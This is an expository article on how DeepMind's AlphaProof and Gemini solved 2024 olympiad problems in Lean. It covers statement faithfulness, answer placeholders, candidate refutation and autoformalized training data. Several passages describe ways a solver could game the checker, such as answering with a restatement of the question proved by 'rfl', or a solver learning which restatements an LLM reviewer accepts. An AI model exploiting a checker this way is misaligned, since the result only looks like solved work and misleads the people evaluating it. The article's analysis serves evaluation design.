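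Myers prefers to test a statement by writing a formal proof based on a human solution. The human solution to the 2001 problem begins by multiplying out the equation, but a Lean user who tried this would soon get stuck, because ordinary algebra fails once b + d − a has become 0. If the statement contained only half of an "if and only if", the writer would notice that half of the human solution was not needed. This method takes a lot of work, and Myers solved only a few of his shortlist problems in Lean. When he published the statements in July 2025, he warned that nobody had carefully checked that they were correct.

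Even a complete proof that follows the human solution might not expose the missing `.Finite` in P6. The writer would show that every value is either 0 or one other number and conclude that there are at most two. Lean would accept the proof because the argument establishes more than the faulty statement requires. The same is true if the translator forgets N in P2. A proof for a sequence that is constant from some point on can be adapted to one that is constant from the start, and the writer might not notice that an easier proof exists.

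Two translators can also write formal statements independently and then try to prove in Lean that each implies the other. If only one of them forgot a condition, the proof will often fail at that point. They can still make the same mistake, especially if they worked from the same faulty English copy.

A less obvious weakness is that proving two theorems equivalent is trivial once both have proofs. A Lean user can derive the second from the first by ignoring the first and repeating the proof of the second. The same method would prove P1 equivalent to any theorem in Mathlib. A useful comparison therefore leaves the answer open and shows that the two statements agree for every possible answer.

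Even a proof that two statements are equivalent can fail to show that they express the same problem if the proof uses the solution. The version of P1 whose sum stops at (n − 1)α has the same solutions as the real one. Somebody who had solved both could prove that a real number satisfies one condition exactly when it satisfies the other, although the conditions add up different terms. An equivalence proof is convincing when it only rearranges definitions, without solving any part of the olympiad problem.

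### DeepMind's statements beside Myers's

For P1 an equivalence proof of the convincing kind takes a few lines. The following proof, written here for illustration, connects the equation between sets that van Doorn posted with the "if and only if" that Myers wrote for each α:

```lean
example (C : ℝ → Prop) (S : Set ℝ) :
    {α | C α} = S ↔ ∀ α, α ∈ S ↔ C α := by
  constructor
  · rintro rfl α
    exact Iff.rfl
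  · intro h
    ext α
    exact (h α).symm
```

Here C is the condition and S is the answer. The proof works for any condition on real numbers and any set, so it cannot depend on facts about floors or integers. The only remaining check is that both versions use the same condition, and they do, including the requirement `0 < n`.

The main choice in P2 is how to state that numbers are positive. Myers's version in Compfiles gives a, b, g and N the type ℕ+, which has no 0, so nobody can forget to exclude it. His solution in Mathlib's archive, documented in *IMO 2024 Q2*, uses separate conditions for g and N, `0 < g` and `0 < N`, as in the direct translation of P2 given earlier. Compfiles lists its version as having a complete solution imported from the archive, so whoever imported it had to adapt the proof to ℕ+.

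The two versions of P6 look least alike. With its variables renamed, the claim by Myers, in *International Mathematical Olympiad 2024, Problem 6*, is:

```lean
(∀ f, Aquaesulian f →
    #(Set.range fun q ↦ f q + f (-q)) ≤ answer) ∧
  ∀ c : ℕ, (∀ f, Aquaesulian f →
    #(Set.range fun q ↦ f q + f (-q)) ≤ c) → answer ≤ c
```

The sign `#` gives the size of a set as a cardinal number, and `Set.range` forms the set of all values of the function after it. The first part requires the answer to be a bound for every aquaesulian function, and the second requires that no smaller natural number be such a bound.

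Each difference from DeepMind's version disappears when a reader expands the definitions:

- Myers writes out the two requirements that DeepMind's `IsLeast` combines.
- Myers's single inequality between cardinal numbers replaces DeepMind's two clauses, on finiteness and `ncard`.
- DeepMind lets c be any integer, as on the contest paper, and Myers allows only natural numbers. A negative c cannot bound the number of values, so the extra integers add no candidates.
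- DeepMind introduces the aquaesulian property as an assumption and Myers defines it, which makes no logical difference.

None of these steps uses the answer 2 or anything else that contestants had to discover about aquaesulian functions. Myers predicted in the forum discussion Wieser started that equivalence proofs would not be hard, but nobody there mentioned having written one for these problems. So the case that the published versions agree rests on comparing them by eye, step by step, though anyone could use Lean to turn the comparison into a proof.

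Myers's versions have also passed the test he recommends. In the same discussion he explained that his Lean proofs follow human solutions, using the official ones for P1 and P6 and, for P2, a simpler argument from the mark scheme by the mathematician Ben Green. AlphaProof's proofs do not provide this kind of check, because the system could use any route that Lean allowed. It is also hard to tell from them whether AlphaProof exploited a loophole. Van Doorn noticed that the proof of P2 begins with an induction on the number 12, written as 10 + 2, which contributes nothing to the argument. In a person's proof, a step like that might suggest an error in the statement, but AlphaProof's proofs contain many odd steps that are merely unnecessary.

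## What counts as an answer in a formal statement

P1, P2, P5 and P6 ask for an answer, so a proof checker cannot check them as written. A theorem needs a definite claim, but "Determine all real numbers α such that …" is an instruction. There is nothing to prove until someone proposes which numbers satisfy the condition.

If the formal statement were only that an answer exists, it would be trivial to prove. For P1, the claim would be that some set contains exactly the real numbers that satisfy the condition. Such a set exists for any condition, namely the set of all real numbers that satisfy it, so the proof would take one line and use no facts about floors.

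Translators therefore choose between two modes. In easy mode, the translator writes the correct answer into the theorem and the solver only has to prove it. In standard mode, which many Lean users call hard mode, the translator leaves an answer placeholder, and the solver has to fill it before proving the theorem. To show P1 in both modes, it is convenient to name its condition first:

```lean
def Works (α : ℝ) : Prop :=
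  ∀ n : ℕ, 0 < n → (n : ℤ) ∣ ∑ i in Finset.Icc 1 n, ⌊i * α⌋
```

In easy mode the answer stands on the right of the equation:

```lean
theorem p1_easy :
    {α | Works α} = {α : ℝ | ∃ k : ℤ, Even k ∧ α = k} := by
  sorry
```

In standard mode there are two gaps, one for the answer and one for the proof:

```lean
def answer : Set ℝ := sorry

theorem p1_standard : {α | Works α} = answer := by
  sorry
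```

Easy mode reveals more about some problems than others. In P5, Turbo the snail can always win by going straight down one column after another, but this may take 2023 attempts. A solver who knows that the answer is 3 also knows that a far better strategy exists.

### Which mode DeepMind used

The published proofs cannot show whether the original statements included the answers or the solver supplied them. All three published statements contain their answers, and a standard-mode theorem looks just like an easy-mode one once a solver has filled the placeholder. The evidence has to come from people who knew what the statements looked like before the solver worked on them.

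Half an hour after Wieser announced the result on the Lean forum, Heather Macbeth, a mathematician who works with Lean, pointed out there that P1, P2 and P6 all need an answer. She asked whether the system had found, for example, the set of even integers, or whether DeepMind had supplied it. She guessed that the system had found it, because the announcement credited AlphaProof with "determining the answer". Kevin Buzzard, a mathematician at Imperial College London, replied, without saying how he knew, that it was the hard version and that otherwise he would have been "ripping the claim to shreds".

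Wieser's reply carries more weight because he worked on the system. He confirmed that the answer to P1 had been blank and added that DeepMind had used "elaborator tricks" to keep AlphaProof from filling the blank with something that changed the type of the equation. (The elaborator is the part of Lean that turns typed text into a precise formal expression.) Two weeks later, in *The set of all even numbers*, AaronHu (2024) asked on the forum whether people or the AI had supplied the answer to P1. Wieser replied that it was one of the "solution candidates" mentioned in Google DeepMind's announcement. He also explained the danger of simply pasting text into the blank, since a program could then paste `Int`, Lean's name for the type of integers.

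Lean can treat a set as the type of its elements, so it would interpret the equation as a claim that two types are equal. Both types are infinite, and their elements can be matched one to one. Lean's axioms do not determine whether two separately defined types of the same size are equal, so AlphaProof could neither prove nor disprove the claim.

In October 2024 Jason Rute, a regular contributor to the forum's machine learning discussions, summarized a talk by David Silver, one of AlphaProof's developers. According to Rute's summary, Silver said that the problems were in hard mode and that Gemini proposed the answers. Hubert and colleagues later gave the same account, saying that the experts put `sorry` where the answer belonged and the system had to generate candidate answers. All of this testimony comes from DeepMind, directly or through Rute's summary, but it is consistent over sixteen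 months and nobody has produced evidence against it.

"Standard mode" describes the system as a whole better than it describes AlphaProof. When Gemini filled the blank with the right answer, AlphaProof received the easy-mode statement. Unlike a prover working in easy mode, it also received hundreds of wrong statements, with no indication of which one was right.

### An answer that repeats the question

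The safeguard Wieser described fixes the type of the answer, but a solver could still give an uninformative answer of that type. In the thread AaronHu started, Mario Carneiro, a longtime developer of Mathlib, asked what prevented the AI from offering P1's own condition as the answer and proving the theorem by `rfl` (short for reflexivity), which proves that a thing is equal to itself. Wieser replied by asking what prevented a human contestant from doing the same.

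A contestant could write that the solutions are the numbers that satisfy the condition, but no marker would accept it. Wieser's comparison therefore implies that whoever reads the answer must decide whether it counts.

Myers illustrates the problem with Fermat's Last Theorem, which he files as Problem 6 of an imaginary Olympiad in 1637. The task is to find every natural number n for which positive integers x, y and z satisfy xⁿ + yⁿ = zⁿ. The answer is {1, 2}, and to prove it a solver would have to prove a theorem that resisted mathematicians for more than 350 years. Alternatively, the solver could write this:

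```lean
def answer : Set ℕ :=
  {n | ∃ x y z : ℕ, 0 < x ∧ 0 < y ∧ 0 < z ∧ x ^ n + y ^ n = z ^ n}

theorem result :
    {n : ℕ | ∃ x y z : ℕ, 0 < x ∧ 0 < y ∧ 0 < z ∧
      x ^ n + y ^ n = z ^ n} = answer := by
  rfl
```

Lean replaces `answer` with its definition, gets the same set on both sides and accepts the proof. The kernel's result is correct, because the theorem is true.

The same trick works for P2, where the answer is also a set. P5 and P6 ask for a number, so a solver would have to give something like "the least n for which Turbo has a winning strategy", which Lean can express with `sInf`. The solver would then have to prove that such an n exists. This is easy in P5, because trying the columns in turn always succeeds within 2023 attempts, so the solver would never need to discover that the answer is 3.

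In P6 the trick saves less work, because the solver could leave out the proof that 1 is too small but would still have to show that some bound works for every aquaesulian function.

### Three answers to P1

Many answers are neither as plain as {1, 2} nor as empty as a copy of the question. Each of these lines could fill the placeholder in P1:

```lean
{α : ℝ | ∃ k : ℤ, Even k ∧ α = k}
{α : ℝ | Works α}
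{α : ℝ | ∃ a : ℤ, α = a ∧ ∀ n : ℕ, 0 < n → 2 ∣ a * (n + 1)}
```

The top line is the set of even integers, written as in AlphaProof's solution. The middle line repeats the original condition. The bottom line is the set of integers a for which a(n + 1)/2 is an integer for every positive n. This line uses divisibility by 2 to avoid Lean's rounded division. All three lines describe the same set, so the theorem is true with any of them.

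A solver could reach the bottom line by stopping partway through a solution. If α is an integer a, the floors are a, 2a, …, na. Their sum is an(n + 1)/2, and dividing by n leaves a(n + 1)/2, which must be an integer for every n. To prove the theorem with this halfway answer, a solver still has to rule out every α that is not an integer, which is the harder part of P1. The only step left is to set n = 2, which makes 3a/2 an integer, so a must be even, and every even a clearly works.

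The halfway answer therefore takes real work to prove, but a reader still has to do some mathematics to learn which numbers it contains. A rule based on the difficulty of the proof would probably allow it, but one based on the form of the answer might not.

### Rules that might separate them

The simplest rules, which would forbid proofs by `rfl` or answers that contain the text of the question, are easy to evade. A solver could add up the floors in the opposite order, and then prove only that the order of addition makes no difference. If the floor symbol were banned too, the solver could restate P1's condition without it, by asking for integers k₁, …, kₙ such that kᵢ ≤ iα < kᵢ + 1 for each i and n divides their sum.

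Contest organisers normally know the official answer, but requiring a proof that the submitted answer equals it would not help, because every answer with a valid proof equals the official one, including the repeated condition. The organisers could instead allow only a weak tactic for the comparison, one that can prove that `∃ k : ℤ, α = 2 * k` describes the even integers but cannot solve P1. This would exclude the repeated condition, but whether the halfway answer was accepted would depend on whether the tactic happened to try n = 2.

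A fixed format works well when the answer is a number or a short list. Myers said in the August 2024 thread that an organiser could reasonably require a fully simplified answer for P2, P5 and P6, and that anyone who knows those answers can see what the simplified form would be. For P5 and P6, a program could check that the solver has written a numeral, such as 3 or 2. The program would have to inspect how the answer is written, because "the least n such that …" also has the type of a natural number.

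For P2, the program could require a list of pairs. Requiring only a `Finset`, Lean's type for finite sets, would be too weak, because a solver who had proved that there are finitely many solutions could turn the original set into a `Finset` without listing any of them. But requiring a list would reveal that the solution set is finite, which the contest paper does not say.

P1 was Myers's example of a problem that would be awkward to mark automatically, since there are several reasonable ways to write the even integers and no way to list them all. An organiser could ask for a first term and a step, with the solutions extending in both directions, so that only the even integers would be accepted, but this would tell the solver that the solutions are evenly spaced. Myers's conventions do not allow a formal statement to reveal anything contestants have to determine. A format general enough for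 all olympiad answers would have to allow functions and sets described by conditions, and it is hard to see how it could do that without also accepting a restatement of the question as an answer.

Myers says that computability in Lean's sense has no bearing on whether something is a proper answer. He allows solvers to mark a definition as noncomputable where they need to, which is when Lean cannot compile it into a program. If an organiser rejected every answer with that mark, the rule would exclude the real number √2, which is a good answer to an olympiad problem but noncomputable in Lean. The rule would also accept an answer to P1 that repeats the problem's condition, because Lean represents a set as a condition on its members and does not require a procedure to test it.

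A stricter version would require a procedure that decides whether any given integer belongs to the set. A solver could adapt the halfway answer to meet this requirement, which it seems to fail because it refers to infinitely many values of n. Keeping only n = 1 and n = 2 would leave the set unchanged and make the test finite, but the answer would be no more informative.

Myers leaves it to a human reviewer to decide whether an answer is genuine or just restates the problem. His conventions define no general form that a program could check. He notes that the Fermat example makes automatic checking look easier than it is, because small sets of small numbers are the simplest case. A reviewer would immediately reject the repeated condition in P1, but two sensible reviewers might disagree about the halfway answer.

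A reviewer also needs to know that the answer means the same thing in Lean as it does to a human reader. The submitted file could contain code that changes the meaning of a symbol, so that `{1, 2}` denotes some other set. Myers suggests putting the text of the approved answer into a clean copy of the problem file and checking that the submitted proof proves that version.

Rute proposed using a language model as the reviewer. Its prompt would include examples of good answers and of answers that are correct but not specific enough, and it would only need to judge answers that had already passed Lean. He was willing to "bet" that it would be reasonably accurate, but he had no measurements. The model would find the halfway answer as hard to judge as a person would, and a solver trained against it might learn which restatements it accepts.

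For the 2024 result, none of this uncertainty matters. The answers in AlphaProof's three proofs match the official ones in both content and form.

### Practice since 2024

Many collections of formal problems use easy mode, which avoids the question of what counts as an answer. In *Discover and Prove*, Liu, Yin and colleagues (2026) counted the problems with an answer placeholder in several well-known collections. They found none in the original miniF2F or in FIMO, a set based on Olympiad shortlist problems, and commissioned Lean experts to write new versions of both. The table gives their counts for the new versions, for PutnamBench, which is drawn from an American undergraduate contest, and for CombiBench, which covers combinatorics.

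| Collection | Problems | With an answer placeholder |
|---|---|---|
| PutnamBench | 660 | 340 |
| CombiBench | 100 | 45 |
| MiniF2F-Hard | 244 | 194 |
| FIMO-Hard | 149 | 70 |

Liu and colleagues add that every autoformalization method they know of writes the answer into the statement, as DeepMind's did for its training problems. Rewriting the older problems in standard mode exposed other faults. In the second problem of the 1962 Olympiad, contestants had to find all real solutions of an inequality. The miniF2F version required a proof that every solution lies in a certain range, but not that every number in that range is a solution. The new version requires the set of solutions, so a solver must prove both.

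They also built a system that divides the work as DeepMind's does. A language model finds an answer, checks its own reasoning and writes the answer into the statement, and a separate prover then attempts the easy-mode theorem. The system proved 36 PutnamBench problems, including 19 with a placeholder for the answer. Liu and colleagues report that leading language models gave the right answer to more than 80% of problems on which formal provers succeeded less than 10% of the time.

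On those figures, finding the answer was not the main obstacle, so easy mode may have inflated the provers' scores less than one might expect. This evidence is limited because Putnam problems and answers have been public for years, and a model may remember some of them. The provers' low success rate also doesn't reflect the best current systems. *Formal Conjectures* (2026), a Google DeepMind paper about a collection of research problems in Lean, describes PutnamBench as close to saturation.

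According to Liu and colleagues, most of the AI systems evaluated at the 2025 Olympiad worked in ordinary language. These systems need no placeholder, and whoever marks their solutions judges both the answer and the argument.

Answers to research problems are harder to check, because there may be no official answer to compare them with. DeepMind's collection contains 7,559 statements, of which 1,642 are open conjectures. One problem is to find the smallest number of colours that can cover the plane so that no two points at distance 1 have the same colour. The collection's online guide, also called *Formal Conjectures*, shows this problem with the required number written as `answer(sorry)`. A solver could replace `sorry` with Lean's expression for "the smallest number of colours" and finish the proof with `rfl`. The guide warns about such trivial answers, and says that judging whether an answer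 is mathematically meaningful is outside the project's scope.

*Advancing Mathematics Research with AI-Driven Formal Proof Search* (2026), on a newer DeepMind system named AlphaProof Nexus, contains a similar template for a yes-or-no question. It concerns sums of two numbers, one with only the digits 0 and 1 in base 3 and the other with only those digits in base 4. The question is whether these sums have positive lower density, which means roughly that they never become a vanishing share of the natural numbers. The system has to fill in a marked value and prove it equivalent to the claim of positive density. A useful value would be `True` or `False`, but Lean would also accept the claim itself, since every claim is equivalent to itself.

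The 2026 paper on the collection describes a new design that removes this possibility for yes-or-no questions. The theorem now states the claim directly, so a solver can only prove it or prove its negation. For questions that ask for a value, the collection has replaced `answer(sorry)` with a separate definition, much as Myers recommends, because external checking programs handle that better. According to the paper, the solver must supply a concrete value. But if that value is a natural number, an expression like "the least n such that …" still has the right type, so someone has to read the answer as well as run the checker.

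## How candidate answers were generated and refuted

Gemini 1.5 Pro proposed 500 candidate answers for each of P1, P2, P5 and P6. It had hand-written examples in its prompt and could run Python programs. Hubert and colleagues report that the candidates included the right answer for all four problems.

DeepMind tuned this step for a measure called pass@k, the chance that at least one of k attempts is right. If each guess is right with probability p, independently of the others, that chance is

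1 − (1 − p)ᵏ.

If its guesses are independent, a model that is right once in a hundred tries has a 99.3% chance of finding the correct answer within 500 guesses, and one that is right once in a thousand has a 39% chance. Assuming independence is optimistic, because a model may repeat the same answer, which doesn't improve its chances. A generator tuned for pass@k should therefore vary its guesses and include some that look unlikely. This produces many plausible wrong answers, which DeepMind accepted because AlphaProof could test them afterwards.

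Hubert and colleagues do not describe the programs Gemini wrote, but P2 shows what a short program can do and how it can mislead. For the pair (2, 3), the greatest common divisor of 2ⁿ + 3 and 3ⁿ + 2 starts 5, 1, 1, 1, 35. Someone who computed only the first four terms might wrongly conclude that the sequence had settled at 1 and add (2, 3) to the solutions.

Having the right answer among 500 candidates is more impressive for some problems than for others. The answers to P5 and P6 are 3 and 2, so a list of the whole numbers from 1 to 500 would have contained both without any mathematics. The answers to P1 and P2 are sets that the guesser has to describe, and no such list covers the possibilities.

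### Ten minutes per candidate

AlphaProof tested each candidate by trying to disprove it, searching for up to ten minutes. Running 500 full searches one after another would take more than 83 hours, but the searches are independent, so with enough machines they could all finish in ten minutes.

Suppose a candidate for P1 is "all the integers". With P1's condition abbreviated as `Works`, as before, AlphaProof would have to prove:

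```lean
theorem not_all_integers :
    {α | Works α} ≠ {α : ℝ | ∃ k : ℤ, α = k} := by
  sorry
```

Two sets differ if a number belongs to only one of them. Here α = 1 is such a number, because it is an integer but its sum at n = 2 is 1 + 2 = 3, which is odd. If the candidate is too small, the counterexample is a number it leaves out. "The multiples of 4" leaves out α = 2, for which the sum is n(n + 1), a multiple of n. This disproof has to cover every n, but only one α. Neither disproof requires AlphaProof to do the hard part of P1, which is to exclude every non-integer.

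A counterexample to a candidate for P2 can take a little more work, because "eventually constant" is a claim about infinitely many terms. For example, one candidate lists (1, 1), (2, 3) and (3, 2). One can refute it with the number 7, which divides both 2ⁿ + 3 and 3ⁿ + 2 when n is 5, 11, 17 and so on, but neither when n is 6, 12, 18 and so on. Their greatest common divisor is therefore a multiple of 7 infinitely often and fails to be one infinitely often, so it never becomes constant. The 7 is 2 × 3 + 1, an instance of the ab + 1 in the official solution. Solving P2 requires applying that idea to all pairs of numbers, not just the one used here.

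For three problems, Hubert and colleagues report the share of wrong candidates that AlphaProof disproved in this way. The last column applies each rate to a hypothetical case in which Gemini produced 499 different wrong answers and one right one.

| Problem | Wrong candidates refuted | Wrong candidates left out of 499 |
|---|---|---|
| P1 | 99% | about 5 |
| P2 | 98% | about 10 |
| P6 | 7% | about 464 |

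The figures in that column are only illustrative. Many of the guesses were equivalent, and Hubert and colleagues do not say how many were distinct or whether their percentages include repeats. The true numbers could be much smaller. If the percentages are rounded to the nearest whole number, there must have been at least 67 wrong candidates for P1 to give 99%, but the 7% for P6 could come from refuting just one candidate out of 14.

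A search for disproofs can miss wrong answers, but it cannot eliminate the right one, because a true statement has no disproof (assuming that Lean's logic is consistent). The fewer wrong candidates survive, the more likely a survivor is to be right. Suppose again that there are 500 different candidates, each equally likely to be right before the test. A survivor then has about one chance in 6 of being right in P1, and about one in 11 in P2. In P6, surviving only raises the chance from one in 500 to about one in 465.

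The search also can't eliminate an answer that merely repeats the question, because that answer is true too. DeepMind must have relied on something else to exclude such answers, perhaps the examples in Gemini's prompt.

### Why P6 was different

Let B be the set of integers c that work as a bound for every aquaesulian function. The formal statement of P6 is then that the candidate is the least element of B. The right answer is 2, so B consists of 2, 3, 4 and so on. A candidate is wrong if it is not in B or if B contains a smaller integer.

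Every candidate above 2 is in B, so AlphaProof could refute it only by proving a smaller bound. Refuting 3 would require proving that no aquaesulian function produces more than two values, which is the harder half of P6. For a larger candidate such as 100, proving a bound of 99 would be enough. That is a weaker claim than a bound of 2 and might conceivably be easier to prove, but it is still a claim about every aquaesulian function, so no single example can establish it.

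The candidate 1 fails for the opposite reason. It is not in B, and one function is enough to show this, but the function has to be aquaesulian and give two different values. The obvious ones do not. Among functions of the form f(x) = ax, only f(x) = x and f(x) = −x are aquaesulian, and for both of them f(r) + f(−r) is always 0. One function that works is

f(x) = 2⌊x⌋ − x,

which is the function ⌊x⌋ − {x} from the description of P6, written without the fractional part.

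To check that it is aquaesulian, note first that adding an integer m to the input adds m to the output, because 2⌊x + m⌋ − (x + m) = f(x) + m. Now x + f(y) is x − y plus the integer 2⌊y⌋, so

f(x + f(y)) = f(x − y) + 2⌊y⌋ = 2⌊x − y⌋ + 2⌊y⌋ − x + y.

The first of the two aquaesulian equations requires this to equal f(x) + y, which is 2⌊x⌋ − x + y. The two expressions are equal exactly when ⌊x − y⌋ = ⌊x⌋ − ⌊y⌋, which happens when the fractional part of x is at least as large as that of y. The second equation is the first with x and y exchanged, so it holds when the fractional part of y is at least as large as that of x. At least one of these conditions is always true, so at least one equation always holds.

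The terms in r cancel in f(r) + f(−r), leaving 2(⌊r⌋ + ⌊−r⌋). This expression takes two values, 0 and −2, so 1 is not a bound.

Only 0 and the negative numbers are easy to refute. The function f(x) = x produces one value, so 0 is too small, and no set has a negative number of elements. Gemini was unlikely to propose such answers, although some of them may account for the 7%. Hubert and colleagues do not say which candidates AlphaProof refuted.

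A prover that could refute both 3 and 1 in this direct way would have both halves of a proof of P6. AlphaProof found that proof only after days of test-time reinforcement learning, so it is not surprising that ten minutes per candidate achieved little. The low refutation rate comes more from the form of the question than from any weakness peculiar to AlphaProof. P5 has the same form. To refute 4, a prover needs a strategy by which Turbo always wins within three attempts, and to refute 2, it must show that no strategy always wins within two. Hubert and colleagues give no refutation rate for P5.

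### How the system arrived at 2

The main text of the *Nature* paper says that, for all the problems that needed an answer, AlphaProof rapidly refuted "the vast majority" of the incorrect candidates, which isolated the correct ones for full proof attempts. That is a fair description of P1 and P2, but it is wrong for P6, where by the paper's own figure 93% of the incorrect candidates survived. The average refutation rate across the three problems was 68%, which is not a vast majority either. The methods section gives the 7% refutation rate for P6 and says in the same sentence that the refutations isolated promising candidates. It does not explain how DeepMind got from the surviving candidates in P6 to the number 2.

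Gowers had described the procedure much earlier, in a reply on X within two days of the announcement. He explained that nobody had told the program what to prove. It had made several hundred guesses, many of them equivalent, ruled out lots of them with simple counterexamples, and then worked on the shortlist that was left. A participant in Wieser's forum thread passed on the main points on 27 July.

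Gowers's account agrees with the later paper on the number of guesses and the method, and it fits the published rates well for P1 and P2. It is harder to reconcile with P6, because the candidates above 2 have no simple counterexamples. If there was a short list for P6, something other than refutation must have made it short.

The most likely explanation is that there were never many different candidates. An answer to P6 is a single integer, and a program can discard repeated integers without proving anything. If Gemini's 500 guesses contained only 15 different numbers, and AlphaProof refuted one of the 14 wrong ones, that would give the published 7% and leave 14 candidates, including the right one. DeepMind could have tried to prove all of these, since test-time reinforcement learning can train on several target problems at once and stops working on each one when it finds a proof. In that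 case, 2 was simply the candidate that AlphaProof proved.

This is a guess, though. The paper also does not rule out that DeepMind ranked the candidates by how often Gemini proposed them and tried only the most frequent, or that a person chose from the list.

The team's other statements don't settle the matter. In October 2024, after David Silver's talk about AlphaProof, Jason Rute wrote on the forum that he could not tell whether the generator of problem variants or the model that proposed answers ran first. The paper places the proposal and refutation of answers before the training on variants. The choice among P6's surviving candidates falls between those two steps. Nobody mentioned that choice in Wieser's thread, whose last messages date from February 2025, nine months before DeepMind published the 7%.

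### Who determined the answer

Google DeepMind's July 2024 announcement credited AlphaProof with finding the answers, but its acknowledgements suggest that they came from outside the prover, as the *Nature* paper later confirmed. The acknowledgements list the three leaders of AlphaProof separately from Alex Davies and Daniel Zheng, who led the work on "informal systems such as final answer determination" with six further contributors. "Informal" here means working in ordinary language and not in Lean.

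There is a good case for crediting Gemini, because AlphaProof can work only on a statement that already contains an answer. If none of the 500 candidates had been right, AlphaProof could have refuted them all without solving the problem.

AlphaProof's proof established which of the 500 candidates for P1 was right. Gemini had proposed the even integers in the same way as it proposed hundreds of wrong sets, and the list gave no reason to believe one candidate more than another. Even if Gemini had ranked one above the rest, the ranking would only have been evidence. The right answer to P5 was also among Gemini's candidates, but without a proof it remained a guess.

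"Determine" in an olympiad problem means both finding the answer and justifying it, and the two models shared that work on P1 and P2. Gemini had to propose the correct set, and AlphaProof refuted nearly all the wrong candidates and then proved the correct one. The combined system therefore determined the answer, and Hubert and colleagues mostly describe it that way, calling AlphaProof the core reasoning engine of a larger pipeline.

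Credit for P6 is harder to assign because the paper doesn't explain how 2 was chosen from the list of 500 candidate answers. Including 2 in a list that long deserves very little credit. If AlphaProof tried to prove many of the values and succeeded with 2, AlphaProof determined the answer. If DeepMind followed Gemini's most frequent guess, Gemini deserves more of the credit. If a person picked 2 from the list, part of the answer came from a human, and P6 was not entirely in standard mode. There is no evidence that a person did this, but the paper's statement that "the system was responsible for generating candidate answers" covers producing the list, not choosing from it.

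In P6, AlphaProof had to find a construction during its search as well as prove the answer. To rule out 1, the Lean proof must contain a function f for which f(x) + f(−x) takes two values. Knowing that the answer is 2 gives no hint of such a function, for example 2⌊x⌋ − x. In Google DeepMind's announcement, Gowers says he is impressed that the program could come up with "a non-obvious construction". The function in P6 would fit that description, but the announcement doesn't identify the construction he meant.

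Contestants try out answers on scrap paper, and the judges see only the solution they submit. One could object that a contestant who handed in 500 answers would get no credit for the right one, but what matters is who selects the answer. In a June 2025 discussion in the Zulip Chat Archive (2025), the public record of the Lean community's forum, a participant proposed that an AI system making several attempts in ordinary language should itself decide which ones deserve consideration, rather than have people pick the best of a hundred.

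Selection is much less of a problem with formal proofs. A person who picks the best of a hundred written solutions may be doing the system's work of separating valid arguments from invalid ones, but with Lean proofs the kernel does that. A set cannot have two different least elements, so AlphaProof's proof that the answer was 2 also refuted every other number, including those that had survived the ten-minute searches.

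## How a model translated the training problems

AlphaProof had trained for weeks to refute false statements before it tested Gemini's candidate answers. For each attempt at a training problem, the program that assigned the work chose at random, with equal odds, whether AlphaProof should prove or disprove the statement. This training required an enormous supply of formal statements.

AlphaProof needed a large and varied collection of formal statements to train on, because mathematics has no single starting position that leads to every problem. Every game of Go starts from an empty board, so DeepMind's earlier program AlphaZero could create all its own practice by playing against itself. People had written very few formal statements, and Hubert and colleagues report that the main training included about 3,500 of them. They also report that DeepMind had about one million problems in ordinary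 language, so it trained a version of Gemini 1.5 Pro to translate these into formal statements.

### Teaching Gemini to write formal statements

DeepMind started with about 2,500 problems, from pre-algebra to olympiad level, that experts had written in Lean. Each training example contained the problem in English, an explanation of how to turn it into Lean, and the formal statement. For P1, such an explanation might cover the separate condition that n is positive and the choice of integer divisibility.

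Experts wrote explanations for only about 50 of the problems. DeepMind showed these to the public Gemini 1.5 Pro model as samples and had it write explanations for the existing translations. DeepMind discarded explanations that broke simple formatting rules and was left with about 7,000 examples, so many problems must have had several explanations.

The next step used AlphaProof itself. For problems that already had an expert version in Lean, the translation model produced new explanations and statements over and over. A version of AlphaProof with a small computing budget then tried to prove that each new statement was equivalent to the expert's:

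```lean
type_of% @generated = type_of% @golden
```

Here `golden` is the expert version, and `type_of%` gives the statement of a theorem when applied to its name. One of Lean's standard axioms makes two propositions equal if each implies the other, so AlphaProof had to prove both implications. When it succeeded, DeepMind added the explanation and the statement to the training data and trained the model again. Repeating this brought the collection to about 70,000 examples. Some of them must share a problem, because each problem needed an expert version. If the expert versions were among the 3,500 human-written statements used in the main training, each problem produced at least 20 examples on average.

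This check is stronger than asking whether a translation looks right, but an equivalence proof means little if AlphaProof can prove both statements separately. The small budget helps prevent this on hard problems, where AlphaProof could not solve either version and had to connect them by rearranging definitions. It helps much less on pre-algebra problems, so some of the 70,000 examples may contain statements that are true but unfaithful, unless something else screened them out.

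The check can also reject good translations. Myers's version of P6 uses cardinal numbers where DeepMind's uses `.Finite` and `ncard`, and a short search might fail to prove the two equivalent. Translations in the experts' style are easier to match, so this training probably pushed the model towards that style.

DeepMind then ran the model on the million problems, and ran it again whenever the model had improved. It kept about 80 different translations of each problem on average, for a total of 80 million statements. The whole process took about 100,000 TPU days (a TPU is a Google chip designed for AI), more than the 80,000 that AlphaProof's main training took. That is a little under two minutes on one chip for each statement.

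Many of the problems asked for an answer. DeepMind collected plausible answers along with the questions, and the model wrote these answers into the formal statements. A wrong answer usually made the statement false, which gave AlphaProof the same kind of exercise as a wrong candidate for P1.

### Why a wrong translation was still useful

A diagram in the announcement showed that the millions of training problems were machine translations of existing problems. Wieser pointed this out to Kevin Buzzard, who had written in Wieser's forum discussion on the day of the announcement that the problems must have been synthetic, because he was not convinced that autoformalization was even "weakly solved". Buzzard's doubt about autoformalization was reasonable, but DeepMind did not need a reliable translator to produce training problems.

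Suppose the English problem is to prove that 24 divides p² − 1 for every prime p greater than 3. Here are three possible translations, written for illustration:

```lean
theorem faithful (p : ℕ) (hp : p.Prime) (h : 3 < p) :
    24 ∣ p ^ 2 - 1 := by sorry

theorem missing_bound (p : ℕ) (hp : p.Prime) :
    24 ∣ p ^ 2 - 1 := by sorry

theorem lost_digit (p : ℕ) (hp : p.Prime) (h : 3 < p) :
    2 ∣ p ^ 2 - 1 := by sorry
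```

The proof of the faithful version factors p² − 1 as (p − 1)(p + 1). The two factors are consecutive even numbers, so one of them is a multiple of 4 and their product is a multiple of 8. One of them is also a multiple of 3, because p is not. The version without the bound is false, and AlphaProof can disprove it by finding the counterexample p = 2, which gives 3. The last version replaces 24 with 2, and its proof needs only the fact that p is odd.

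All three are legitimate exercises. Lean checks the proof or disproof of each, so AlphaProof never receives credit for an invalid argument, and a disproof is as useful for training as a proof. According to Jason Rute's summary of David Silver's talk, DeepMind did not mind whether a translation was true or false, for the same reason.

The program that handed out problems also limited the time AlphaProof spent on bad ones. It gave each statement a weight based on recent attempts and chose those with higher weights more often. Hubert and colleagues published the settings in the supplement to their paper.

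| Result of recent attempts | Weight |
|---|---|
| Untried, tried only a few times, or solved only sometimes | 1 |
| Still unsolved after 8 attempts | 0.1 |
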